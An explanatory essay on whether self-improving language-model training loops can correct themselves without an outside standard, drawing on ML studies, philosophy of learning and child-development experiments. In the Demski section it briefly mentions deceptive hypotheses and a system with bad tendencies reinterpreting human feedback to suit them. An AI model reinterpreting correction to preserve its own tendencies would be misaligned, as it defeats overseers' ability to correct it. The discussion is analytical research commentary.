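# Whether self-improving AI training loops can correct themselves without an external standard

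## What a self-correcting training loop is, and where its standard can come from

A self-improvement loop is a training cycle in which a machine-learning model produces outputs, something assesses them, and the model learns from the result. Each round starts with the model produced by the previous one. Researchers have built many such loops around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) attribute the interest in these loops to the fact that expert human feedback is expensive and the possibility that people stop being informative graders once a model is about as good as they are.

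A model can only improve by some measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines improvement relative to an evaluator, which might be a proof checker, a person, another model or the model itself. An evaluator can be wrong, so we need to distinguish it from the *standard* it ought to track. A standard is whatever makes an output correct or good, whether or not anything in the loop represents it. For example, 408 is the correct product of 17 and 24 even if nothing in the loop can calculate it. The question is whether a loop can move towards a standard that nothing outside it supplies and that the model does not already encode.

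### One round of the loop

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what text it produces. Pretraining sets most of these weights by training the model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the output the developers want. Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a numerical reward for each output the model produces, and adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

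A round of self-improvement usually begins with a set of questions. The model answers each one several times, and the answers differ because it samples its words partly at random. These answers are unlabelled, so something must assess them before they can be used for training. Yang and colleagues describe three forms of assessment, each with its own kind of update. A filter discards some answers, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the rest. A ranking yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and the update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A score for each answer serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the next round, the updated model answers the same questions or new ones.

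In Self-Instruct, an earlier method, a model writes a batch of training examples, a filter removes the bad ones, and the model trains once on the rest. Yang and colleagues do not count this as a loop of the kind described here, because the updated model never generates and scores a new batch.

Changing the weights is also different from revising an answer. If a user tells a chatbot that its third step contains an error and it tries again, the second answer may be better, but the next user gets the same model as before. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by how long the feedback's effect lasts. Feedback at the time of answering affects a single episode, unless the system stores it in a memory, whereas feedback used in training affects everything the model does afterwards. A bad update can therefore spoil many answers, and it also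 alters the model that will produce and perhaps judge the next batch.

Calling a training loop "self-improving" reveals little about who judges the model's work. Yang and colleagues apply the term to any automated loop, including one with a stronger teacher model or an outside verifier. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that generates its own training experience, but a separate frontier model diagnoses its failures and a person approves each new version. The stated reason is that a model diagnosing its own failures "would reinforce its own errors". Here, the narrower term *closed loop* means a loop in which every assessment comes from the model's own outputs or internal states.

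### Where the standard can sit

One possible source is an *outside signal*, meaning information that enters during training, does not come from the model, and can contradict it. Examples include answer keys, human labels and the result of running a program. STaR, a method from 2022, uses known correct answers and keeps only the chains of reasoning that end in them.

People can also write a standard before the loop starts and leave it unchanged. Such a *fixed standard* might be a test suite or a list of principles. Tayal and colleagues cite Constitutional AI, also from 2022, in which the filter is adherence to written safety principles. When a computer runs a fixed test suite, each result is an outside signal. But when the model reads the principles and decides whether its own answer complies, the judgment comes from the model, even though people wrote the principles.

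The remaining possibility is a *latent standard*, which the model already encodes from earlier training on human data but does not reliably follow in its outputs. The simplest way to use it is majority voting, in which the model answers one question many times and is then trained as if its most frequent answer were correct. An answer that the model produces and training treats as correct is called a *pseudo-label*.

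A made-up example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times. It gives 408, the right answer, three times. Four times it works out 340 and 68 correctly but forgets to carry when it adds them, and gets 308. Once it gives 406. Now run one round of the same loop with three different filters. The calculator keeps only 408. The written rule requires the last digit of the answer to match the last digit of 7 × 4, which is 8. The vote keeps the most common answer. If training worked perfectly, the new model would produce only the answers that survived, in their old proportions:

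| Answer | Before | After calculator | After written rule | After vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 3 in 8 | always | 3 in 7 | never |
| 308 | 4 in 8 | never | 4 in 7 | always |
| 406 | 1 in 8 | never | never | never |

The rule is true, and it removes one error. But it also raises the rate of the more common error from 50 to 57 percent, and further rounds change nothing because 308 and 408 both satisfy the rule. The vote is worse, because it turns a mistake the model made half the time into one it makes every time.

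But if the model had started with 408 in five of the eight answers, the vote would have picked 408 and produced exactly the same model as the calculator. The procedure is the same in both cases and only the starting model differs, so the loop's votes alone can't show which case it is. Yang and colleagues note that voting has this weakness in general, because the answers of a model with a systematic bias can converge on a consistent mistake.

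Researchers often track such changes with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For the single question above, one sample has a 37.5 percent chance of being right before training, and four independent samples have about an 85 percent chance of including a right answer. After the bad vote, both chances are zero. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a larger k helps distinguish a model that has learned to give an answer more reliably from one that can now reach answers it almost never reached before.

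Unlike the updates in the table, real updates move probabilities only part of the way, and training on one question affects the answers to others.

### Noticing an error, locating it, and knowing what would be better

"Correcting oneself" covers at least three tasks: detecting an error, locating it, and fixing it. The model that wrote 340 + 68 = 308 could detect an error without a calculator, because the sum is smaller than 340. But it could not tell from this alone whether the addition was wrong or the 340 might be too large. Even if it traced the error to the addition, it would still need the right sum, since changing 308 to 398 would remove the visible conflict and leave the answer wrong.

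*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates detection, localisation and correction in much this way, and finds that success at one is a poor predictor of success at another. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong answers to school mathematics problems as wrong, but fixed only 45 when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of 148 and fixed 43. It could fix more than it recognised because a model can repair an answer by solving the problem again, without identifying the mistake. The study is small and its models are old, so the separation between these abilities deserves more weight than the exact rates.

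Language models often fail to find the error in a solution, even when they have a correct solution to compare it with. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, asked models to identify the first mistake in worked solutions to tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.87 percent of the time, while untrained human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the same tasks. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models a correct solution for comparison, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the first wrong step from 54 to 64 percent on one dataset and from 39 to 44 percent on a harder one.

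The evidence conflicts on whether knowing where a mistake is is enough for a model to correct it. Tyen and colleagues found that models could correct their reasoning well once they knew the mistake's location. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini repaired 16.9 percent of its wrong answers when told only that they were wrong, and between 19 and 20 percent when also told roughly where. The tasks may explain some of the gap. In a mechanical task such as sorting words, retrying the faulty step is likely to work, but knowing which step to redo helps little if the model lacks the right idea.

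Small models struggle to write useful hints even when given the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own failed reasoning and the correct answer, and had them write a hint that did not reveal the answer. When the models used their own hints, their accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average.

Better prompting can improve self-correction. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models reason in separate steps, identify the first bad one, and restart from the step before it. When an outside check told the models which answers were wrong, so that they only had to locate and fix the errors, the method gave gains of 20 to 40 percent. Without the check, the net gain was smaller but still positive, though the same experiments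 showed that other self-correction methods can break more answers than they fix.

A training loop can choose among eight complete answers without finding the faulty line in any of them. It still has to judge which answers are better, because every filter, ranking or score favors some outputs over others. Much of the theory of closed loops therefore depends on whether a model judges answers better than it produces them, a difference that researchers call the generation-verification gap.

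### Standards of fact and standards of quality

Arithmetic is easy to check because a calculator can settle any dispute. Proof checkers and software tests do something similar for parts of mathematics and programming. No comparable tool exists for judging whether a poem is good, a reply is tactful, or a research question is worth a year of work.

Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by the results of running code, learned judges, and the model's own confidence or self-agreement. In the literature they surveyed, the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement tend to use the higher-ranked signals, though Chen and colleagues present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Signals ranked below proof checkers can miss errors even on checkable tasks. For example, a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

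The distinction between fact and quality only roughly matches the distinction between what people can and cannot check. Some questions of fact, such as whether an unproved conjecture is true, have no available check, and judgements of quality can have an outside signal because people can supply labels. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark that compares models' verdicts on 1,099 research proposals with human reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve frontier models were too optimistic. The comparison is informative, but the reviewers' scores are fallible evidence of soundness, unlike 408, which is the exact answer to 17 × 24. For questions of taste or ethics, people disagree about whether there is anything beyond the labels for them to be evidence of.

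Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed research direction from deciding which directions are worth considering. A loop with an accurate evaluator could improve steadily at a task that is no longer worth doing. Its scores would still look good, because they measure progress on the task and not the task's value.

### A weak question and a strong one

The question of whether a training loop can correct itself has a weak form and a strong form, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones. In the weak form, the question is whether a loop can improve with no outside signal during training. The loop may still use a fixed standard that people wrote beforehand or a latent one left over from pretraining. In the strong form, the question is whether a loop can move towards a standard when there is none anywhere in the system, meaning no outside signal, nothing written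 in advance, and nothing encoded in the model. Movement by luck would not count, so the process itself would have to make steps towards the standard more likely than steps away from it.

The model that initially answered 408 five times out of eight is an easy example of self-correction in the weak form, at least on one question. It has no bearing on the strong form, because the model favoured 408 after learning from text by people who could multiply, and the vote made that existing tendency more reliable.

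Closed loops can also fail to improve without showing any internal sign of it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which systems had to recover the hidden process that generated their data. A closed self-training loop finished with an accuracy of 0.538 on outside tests, about where it began, while a loop with independent verification reached 0.990. Both fitted the evidence they had accepted perfectly, so this kind of consistency does not prove that a loop is improving. This is one experiment, and the voting example shows that closed loops do not always stall.

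The strong form is much harder to test on language models. Any model pretrained on human text may have already absorbed the relevant standard, even if it can't state the standard or follow it reliably. A clean test would need a standard that the training data did not convey, and the experimenters would have to measure progress towards it without letting their measurements influence the training.

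## The argument that a learner must already know its goal

The strong form of the question may be hard to settle by experiment, but an old philosophical argument implies that experiments are unnecessary. According to this argument, no learner, whether a child, a scientist or a language model, can aim for a standard it doesn't already have. If that is right, a closed loop can at best bring out what was in the model before the loop began.

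### From Meno's question to the learning paradox

The argument goes back to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates proposes to search for the nature of virtue although neither he nor Meno can say what it is. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it (80d). Socrates restates the problem as a dilemma in which people can't inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for (80e).

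Plato's answer is that the soul knew everything before birth, so learning is a kind of remembering. To show this, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry to double the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy suggests four-foot sides, which would give sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, gets nine, and admits that he doesn't know the answer. Socrates draws a diagonal across the original square, and the boy works out by answering questions that a square built on that line would cover eight square feet.

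Few people now accept this as evidence of an earlier life. But the boy could tell that sixteen and nine were wrong before he had any idea which line was right. He had help, since Socrates chose the questions and drew the diagonal.

In *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning* (1981), the philosopher of education Hugh Petrie considered Meno's problem the basic problem of education, because it makes learning look either trivial or impossible. He argued that the usual approaches to teaching address only one half of the dilemma.

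The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied the dilemma to concepts. Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, sets out Fodor's 2008 version in four steps:

1. Learning a concept is a rational process, unlike acquiring it from a pill or a blow to the head.
2. The only plausible rational process is to form hypotheses and test them.
3. To form the relevant hypothesis, a learner must be able to think it, and that requires the very concept to be learned.
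4. So nobody can learn a concept.

To learn the concept green by testing hypotheses, someone would have to test the hypothesis that "green" applies to green things and to nothing else, but a person without the concept can't even consider this. Fodor's own statement of the argument relies on his theory that thoughts consist of symbols in the head. Thornton points out that the argument works without that theory, because anyone who tests a hypothesis has to be able to think it.

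Fodor had earlier used similar reasoning against the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build more powerful ways of thinking out of weaker ones. Fodor replied that learning can't give people a richer system of concepts than the one they have, because they can only form hypotheses using the concepts in that system. They can discover which of those hypotheses are true, but they can't discover anything that those concepts can't express.

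Education researchers call this the learning paradox, a name they associate with a 1985 paper by Carl Bereiter. He was concerned with theories in which children's own mental activity produces their more advanced thinking. For that activity to explain the result, the child seems to need a mental structure at least as complex as the one it is building. Susan Carey's *Cognitive Science and Science Education* (1986) describes a related paradox in the classroom. Pupils understand a science lesson by connecting it to the ideas they already have, but the lesson is meant to replace those ideas.

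Roth (2011), in *Through the eyes of the learner*, presents the paradox as the problem of how people can aim to learn something they don't know exists. Columbus could not have intended to sail to the Americas, because he didn't know they were there. Roth tested this on himself by cycling the same 25-kilometre route for 20 days, writing down beforehand what he expected to see and afterwards what he remembered. On about the seventh day he noticed a pair of silos large enough to show up in aerial photographs. He had already ridden past them six times, but he could not have been looking for them because he didn't know they existed. He concludes that learning is partly something that happens to people rather than something they set out to do.

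This is one man's diary, but it suggests an answer to Meno: people find things without searching for them. Roth could find the silos only because they stood 200 metres from the road whether or not he noticed them, and he had a new chance to see them every day. A closed loop has nothing like the silos, because it only examines material that comes from the model.

### Piaget and the argument from conflict

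Piaget's account of development rests on assimilation, in which a child fits a new experience into her existing categories, and accommodation, in which she changes the categories to suit the experience. An experience that doesn't fit puts her thinking out of balance, and her efforts to restore the balance, which Piaget called equilibration, drive her development. The trigger is *cognitive conflict*, in which a learner notices that two of its beliefs, or a belief and an experience, don't fit together.

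In a common illustration, a three-year-old who grew up on a farm sees his first elephant and calls it a horse. His mother tells him that it isn't one. He can ignore her, stretch his idea of a horse to include elephants, or form a new category. Any of these would resolve the conflict, but only the new category would bring him closer to the way adults classify animals. The conflict began with his mother's correction, and without it he could have gone on believing that the elephant was a horse.

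Roth thinks Piaget took too much for granted about what children perceive. Piaget expected children to work out from a balance beam how weight and distance offset each other. But to do this they must already see the weights as weights and the distances as distances, and even older students may see only objects hanging in various places.

These ideas combine into a general argument against self-correction. No single author states it in the following form, which is a reconstruction:

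1. A learner has reason to revise a belief only when it registers a conflict.
2. A conflict shows that two things do not fit together. It does not show which of them should give way.
3. To choose correctly more often than luck would allow, the learner needs a standard that favours the better of the two.
4. In a closed loop, nothing outside the learner supplies this standard.
5. So the learner must already hold the standard, and it can't acquire the standard by resolving conflicts.

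The second premise is hard to dispute. Roth describes a physics class that watched a demonstration with a rotating stool and a bicycle wheel, with the wheel's axle at right angles to the stool's. According to the theory, the person on the stool should not have turned. Of the 23 students, 18 reported movement and 5 reported none. The disagreement showed that some of them were mistaken, but not which ones. Teachers often settle such disputes by a vote, but here a vote would have produced the wrong answer. The five students who saw no movement gave explanations more or less in line with accepted physics, but the others would have needed to know the physics already to recognize this.

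The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose a learner has 100 pairs of conflicting beliefs, one true and one false in each pair, and drops one belief from every pair. If it chooses by coin toss, it will keep about 50 true beliefs and 50 false ones. It has removed all the conflicts, but its beliefs are no more likely to be true than before. A learner that chooses correctly 60 percent of the time would keep about 60 true beliefs, and one that chooses correctly 40 percent of the time would keep about 40. All three learners end up with no conflicts, so none of them can tell from its own consistency how well it chose.

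The ten extra true beliefs in the 60 percent case must come from something that correlates with the truth, but this is a much weaker requirement than already holding a standard. The learner might have an ability it can't put into words, feedback from the world that rewards its better attempts, or a habit that happens to suit the problem, such as preferring simpler explanations. Whether the conclusion rules out anything interesting depends on which of these count as holding a standard.

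### Revision without conflict

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. In *Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation*, Ohlsson (2013) disputes the idea that conflict is what changes people's minds. He identifies four principles behind much of the research on belief change: people should base their beliefs on evidence, hold them as firmly as the evidence warrants, resolve contradictions in favour of the better-supported belief, and revise any belief that new evidence contradicts. Ohlsson accepts these as sensible rules for a rational agent but denies that they describe how human minds work.

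Ohlsson draws some of his support from classroom research, including a 2001 review by Margarita Limón, who found that confronting students with contradictory evidence generally failed to change their understanding deeply. He also observes that many people have firm opinions about austerity or gun control without having seen any relevant data. He thinks people form most general beliefs by accepting what others tell them or by inferring them from what they already believe. He admits that these observations are informal, and few studies examine how people form beliefs in ordinary life. Experiments in which children encounter a conflict and get no feedback test the premise more directly.

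In the theory that Ohlsson prefers, each belief has a utility, a number that reflects how well actions based on it have worked. The chance that a person acts on a belief is its share of the total utility of all the beliefs that apply. After the action, the utility changes as follows:

new utility = old utility + α × (R − old utility)

Here R is the reward from the environment and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose an old belief has a utility of 0.6 and a new one has 0.2, so the person acts on the new belief 25 percent of the time. If α is 0.25 and the new belief earns a reward of 1 whenever the person uses it, its utility rises from 0.2 to 0.4, then 0.55, then about 0.66. After three successes the new belief has overtaken the old one, which may never have failed, so the change didn't require a conflict.

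The formula comes from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, which assigns utilities to rules for action. Extending it to beliefs is Ohlsson's own hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a new belief with a utility of zero would never be tried, and he suggests several ways around this problem, such as giving new beliefs a random starting utility.

Even if Ohlsson is right, the larger argument still holds, because R now has the role that premise 3 gave the standard. If a learner used its own current estimate as R, the difference in brackets would be zero and the utility would not change. R therefore has to come from a source that can give a different value. In Ohlsson's theory this source is the outcome of an action, which is an outside signal.

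The theory also implies that people move towards useful beliefs, which may not be true. Ohlsson's best example is the medieval theory that an object keeps moving only as long as a force acts on it. Newton's physics contradicts this. But because friction is present everywhere on the Earth's surface, someone who wants to keep a cart moving will do equally well with either theory, and feedback from the cart would never correct the mistake.

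### Wittgenstein's diary and the morning paper

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical doubt about whether a learner with only its own impressions to go on has a goal at all. In section 258 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man can rely only on his own impression to judge whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. Whatever seems right to him will therefore be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to talk about "right" here.

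Section 265 is about trying to check one impression against another. Someone unsure when a train leaves might try to picture the timetable, but if the picture comes from the same unreliable memory, it can't confirm the departure time. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

If a smudge on one copy of a newspaper turns a 3 into an 8, a reader can catch the error by checking a second copy, but no number of copies will show that the reporter got the story wrong. Majority voting over a model's own answers has the same limit. A mathematical proof shows that, in general, consistency doesn't single out the truth.

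The argument about the diary applies more to some things a model might learn than to others. A model that always answers 308 to 17 × 24 is still wrong, so a loop that trains on its own arithmetic has a goal it can miss. A loop that trains a model to write poems that the model itself rates highly is closer to the diary. If nothing beyond the model's ratings makes one poem better than another, the loop can't be right or wrong about poetry.

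A later argument, which Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein, raises a problem even for arithmetic. Thornton explains it with someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of this person's past sums fit both operations. When she has to add 68 and 57, nothing in her past sums shows whether she should say 125 or 5 to go on as before. Her training may dispose her to say 125, but a disposition only determines what she will say, not whether it is correct, since people can be disposed to make mistakes.

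Philosophers disagree about whether Kripke's argument shows that there is no fact about what anyone means. John McDowell thinks it rests on an assumption that Kripke never defends. The argument here needs only the weaker claim that a learner's past outputs fit many different standards and can't by themselves determine which one its next output should meet.

### Knowing more than one can say

Meno asked how anyone would recognise an answer they didn't have. The boy in the dialogue could recognise it because he knew what eight square feet meant and could count, so he could test an answer without already knowing the right one. Many problems allow this kind of test. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue may see at once that a suggested word fits, and checking a completed sudoku is much easier than completing it.

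A learner may also have a test that it can't describe. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020), a proposal for research on making AI systems behave as they should, takes its main example from language. Native speakers make mistakes but can usually spot and correct them, so they are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it. They do this without explicitly knowing the rules, which linguists are still working out. Demski suggests that this ability lets people generate some of their own training material.

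The argument from conflict therefore has little force against the weak form of the question. It implies that the learner must already hold a standard, and a speaker who corrects her own slips does hold one. She uses it to judge her sentences, even though they don't always meet it. Bringing a model's outputs into line with its better judgements would improve the model, and the argument gives no reason to think that a loop can't do this. Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular model judges outputs better than it produces them, and theorists have worked out mathematically what follows if it does.

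The reply is less helpful for the strong form, because an implicit standard must have a source. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes contrasts two explanations of how people come to follow and enforce norms. The prevailing theory is that humans inherit mental mechanisms that evolved specifically for handling rules, while Heyes prefers a cultural explanation. In both cases the standard comes from outside the individual's own reflection, either from the natural selection of her ancestors or from the people around her.

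The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg thinks a learner can have some sense of what is correct before it has any standard. She calls this *primitive normativity*, a sense of what is appropriate that does not depend on first recognising a rule. Thornton examines her proposal in detail. In one of her examples, a child who has learned to count in twos says "42" after "40". The child hasn't grasped the rule "add two", but unlike a trained parrot, she takes "42" to be the appropriate thing to say. Another child, who doesn't yet have the concept green, puts a green spoon in a box of green things and feels that it belongs there.

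Thornton finds two possible readings of this, and Ginsborg seems committed to the one in which the child has no conception of what her latest step has in common with the earlier ones. Thornton objects that this reading leaves no difference between following a rule and happening to conform to it, because the child cannot fail at what she is trying to do unless she has some idea of what that is.

Julia Tanney, another philosopher, is less worried about that difference. She argues that someone with no training who solves a Rubik's Cube deserves the prize whether or not they had any rules in mind. This seems right about prizes, and people who use a language model also mostly care whether its answers are correct. But the judges can check the solution because they can see the colours on the cube. Tanney's example shows that a solver can succeed without representing the rules, but it doesn't explain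 how someone who couldn't see the colours would get closer to a solution.

On Thornton's preferred reading, the child has a *local conception*, a limited standard that she can demonstrate with examples but not define. It might cover the bright greens of toys but leave her undecided about very dark greens or green glass. She acquires the full concept by comparing her sorting with other people's use of the word "green". This breaks the circle in Fodor's argument, because she needs only her local conception to wonder whether their word covers the things she has been putting together.

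Thornton acknowledges that his solution is partial. A local conception is already a concept, so he has not explained how a learner with no standard acquires its first one. His solution also depends on other speakers, because the child's early sorting can be extended in several ways. If she had only her own boxes to consult, she could include turquoise or leave it out, and either choice would be equally consistent with her earlier sorting.

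### Selection without a goal in mind

Evolution produced eyes without any organism representing an eye as its goal. Organisms varied, some variants left more offspring than others, and the process repeated. The psychologist Donald Campbell believed that all knowledge grows in a similar way, through "blind variation and selective retention". Petrie drew on Campbell's ideas in his answer to Meno. A learner that has outgrown its old categories can try new ones without knowing in advance which will work, and keep those that succeed when tested against the world.

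This is a good reply to the claim that a learner must already hold its goal, because a process can move reliably towards a standard that it doesn't represent. But something has to do the selecting. In evolution this is the environment, which kills organisms with bad eyes independently of any judgment the organisms make. Campbell's model therefore puts the standard outside the learner, which premise 4 of the reconstructed argument rules out for a closed loop. Without selection, only variation would remain, and variation alone has no tendency to improve anything.

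Campbell also allowed for selectors inside the learner. An animal that rejects bitter food doesn't have to be poisoned to learn what is dangerous, because the bitter taste stands in for the poison's effects. But earlier selection by the environment shaped the animal's sense of taste, and it can miss a poison that isn't bitter. Similarly, a language model's ability to judge answers comes from its training on human text.

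Ohlsson adds that evolved selectors may not track truth, because natural selection can't act directly on whether a belief is true, only on how its owner behaves. People who believe lightning expresses the anger of the gods will take shelter from a storm just as quickly as people who know it is an electrical discharge. Selection can therefore favour sheltering without favouring either explanation.

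### When fitting together is what counts

For some purposes, a learner only has to remove its conflicts. A novelist who wants the dates in her plot to agree doesn't need to consult anything outside the book. Some philosophers similarly think that people justify their moral beliefs by adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. According to coherence theories of truth, a belief is true if it belongs to a suitably coherent system.

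If coherence is the standard, a conflict is enough to guide the learner, because resolving it in any way is progress. This is consistent with the conclusion that the learner must already hold the standard, but it makes that requirement easy to meet, since a learner that can detect conflicts already has a test for coherence.

But incompatible systems can each be coherent. The novelist could make her dates agree by moving either the wedding or the funeral, and neither version would be mistaken. A detective with the same two dates can't choose, because the wedding actually happened on a particular day. So the appeal to coherence works only where there is nothing further to be right about, and anyone who uses it to defend a closed loop has to show that the loop's task is of that kind. Physics and arithmetic are not of that kind, and philosophers have long disputed whether ethics is.

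Coherence can still be useful evidence even when it isn't the standard. If a new claim conflicts with a thousand beliefs that a learner acquired in different ways, the claim is probably false, provided that most of those beliefs are true and their errors don't have a common cause. If the learner began with mostly false beliefs, the same reasoning would lead it to reject true claims.

### Learning when every source is fallible

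Demski's proposal is mostly about a different gap between learner and standard. In statistics and machine learning, a *gold standard* is a measure that researchers treat as the truth so that they can score everything else against it. Demski thinks that correct behaviour often has no such measure. For example, no gold standard exists for correct English, because speakers make mistakes, grammar books contain errors, and individual readers misjudge usage. All of these still provide evidence about correct usage, and nearly everyone learns to speak.

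Children learn without a gold standard, but they still get an outside signal, because they hear other people talk all day and are contradicted when they say something odd. The example therefore shows that the teacher doesn't have to be perfect, but not that a closed loop can find a standard. Demski adds that learners sometimes become better than their teachers. This can happen when teachers make different mistakes, because a pupil who learns what the teachers have in common avoids many of their individual errors.

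It can be hard to know which teachers to trust, though. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) presents an impossibility theorem for crowd labelling without a gold standard.

In principle, a Bayesian learner can learn from fallible evidence. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it can consider, and updates these probabilities on new evidence. If someone labels a picture as a cat, the learner can treat the label as strong evidence and still revise its conclusion later. But as Demski notes, this works only if the prior is right. A learner that starts out certain that a reliable teacher is lying will draw the wrong lesson from everything the teacher says. Meno's problem therefore remains, as the question of where the learner gets the right prior. Demski guesses that copying it from humans would get a system "99% of the way", but not all the way,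 because people don't fully endorse their own reactions.

Engineers might try to avoid the problem by having the system learn more of the standard. If they don't trust themselves to write down the right values, they can have it learn values from people. But then they must specify how it should learn them, and they may get that wrong. They could have it learn that method too, but they would then have to specify how it learns the method, and so on without end. Demski would like to replace this series with one learner that accepts feedback at every level, including feedback about how it interprets feedback. Such a system might discover, for example, that a person's ratings are less reliable just before lunch.

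He also wants people to be able to correct how a system reasons, not only its answers, but this is difficult. Suppose a Bayesian learner has four hypotheses, each with a probability of 25 percent, and two of them are nearly identical programs that would deceive its users. If someone notices and deletes one of the two, the remaining probabilities must add to 100 percent, so the other deceptive program's probability rises to about 33 percent, as do those of the two remaining hypotheses.

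To avoid this, the system has to generalise from the deletion and lower its confidence in similar hypotheses. It must judge for itself which hypotheses are similar in the way that matters, and Demski acknowledges that a system with bad tendencies could reinterpret the feedback to suit them. He hopes for what he calls a basin of attraction, in which a system that starts out good enough interprets feedback well enough to become better. This is a plausible picture of self-correction, but it depends heavily on the starting point, because a system that starts outside the basin might examine itself just as thoroughly and get worse.

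Demski's first design used *quantilizers*, which choose at random among the highest-scoring few percent of a set of reasonably safe options. Because the scores may be wrong, this is less risky than always taking the top option. Quantilizers also select the scoring rules that other quantilizers use. Demski's follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, explains why this model "wasn't great" and describes his growing suspicion that quantilizers are the wrong place to start.

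In a review of the original proposal, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman question whether language has a single standard for a learner to approach. Journalists and novelists have different obligations to the facts, and readers tolerate different things in different genres. The reviewers think a system with superhuman command of language would be one that outperformed people at many separate tasks, rather than one that had come closer to a single ideal of good usage.

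The reviewers also ask what would correct the highest level of such a system. Demski suggests that a principle such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, could guide learning at every level. Jérémy asks what would then give feedback on how the system applies the razor. A level that accepts feedback about itself would stop the regress, but its conclusions would depend heavily on its prior. Two systems with different priors could both scrutinise their own reasoning and settle on different norms, and the reviewers see no guarantee that they would converge.

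## Experiments with children who met conflict but got no feedback

If the argument from conflict is right, and a disagreement doesn't show which side should give way, then children who settle their disagreements without outside help should get worse about as often as they get better. Psychologists can test this prediction. Those who followed Piaget expected more improvement than decline, and in their experiments, a child who understood a problem usually persuaded a less advanced partner and rarely got worse.

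Tudge (1992), in *Processes and consequences of peer collaboration*, tested this with 153 children aged 5 to 9 at a school in Ithaca, New York. He found that as many children declined as improved, and that both changes lasted.

### A balance beam that never moved

The children had to predict how a beam would tip. The beam had sticks at regular distances on either side of its centre, and wooden blocks under both ends kept it level. The children saw it move freely at the start, but after that the blocks stayed in place, so they never saw who was right. Tudge put metal nuts on the sticks in 14 arrangements. Each time, the child said whether the beam would tip left, tip right or balance if the blocks were removed, and explained why.

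The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre. Three weights on the second stick give 6 and two weights on the fourth stick give 8, so the beam tips towards the two weights. None of the children used this method at the start, but their partial methods fell into a clear order. Tudge numbered them as follows, adapting a scale by the psychologist Robert Siegler:

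| Rule | What the child predicts | Children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The side with more weights goes down. If the numbers are equal, the child guesses. | 11 |
| 2 | The side with more weights goes down. If the numbers are equal, the beam balances. | 52 |
| 3 | As in Rule 2, but the child sometimes considers distance when the numbers are equal. | 24 |
| 4 | The side with more weights goes down. If the numbers are equal, the side with weights further out goes down. | 35 |
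| 5 | Distance matters even when the numbers differ, but the child guesses how to combine the two. | 31 |
| 6 | The child multiplies weight by distance and is always right. | 0 |

Rules 2 and 4 give a definite answer to every problem, while children who use Rules 1, 3 and 5 have to guess at some of them.

A few days later, 41 of the children worked through similar problems alone. Another 38 worked with a partner who used the same rule, and 74 with a partner whose rule was one or two steps higher or lower. When partners made different predictions, Tudge asked them to explain their reasons to each other and agree on one answer, and then moved out of earshot. They got no feedback from him or from the beam. He tested each child alone a few days afterwards and again at least four weeks after that.

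The table gives the average rule at each stage. Tudge counted only one randomly chosen member of each pair so that the results would be independent.

| Group | Before | During the session | Days later | At least a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Partner with the same rule | 3.16 | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.79 |
| Weaker member of a mismatched pair | 2.42 | 3.26 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
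| Stronger member of a mismatched pair | 4.29 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 3.65 |

Weaker partners gained about two thirds of a rule and stronger partners lost about as much. Across both groups, the average gain was about a twentieth of a rule, close to what would happen if each pair had tossed a coin to decide which of their two rules to keep.

The results for whole pairs are similar. A child improved in 23 pairs, a child got worse in 21, nobody changed in 10, and the partners compromised in two others. Among the mismatched pairs alone, 20 improved and 14 got worse, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 39 percent of the time if improvement and decline were equally likely.

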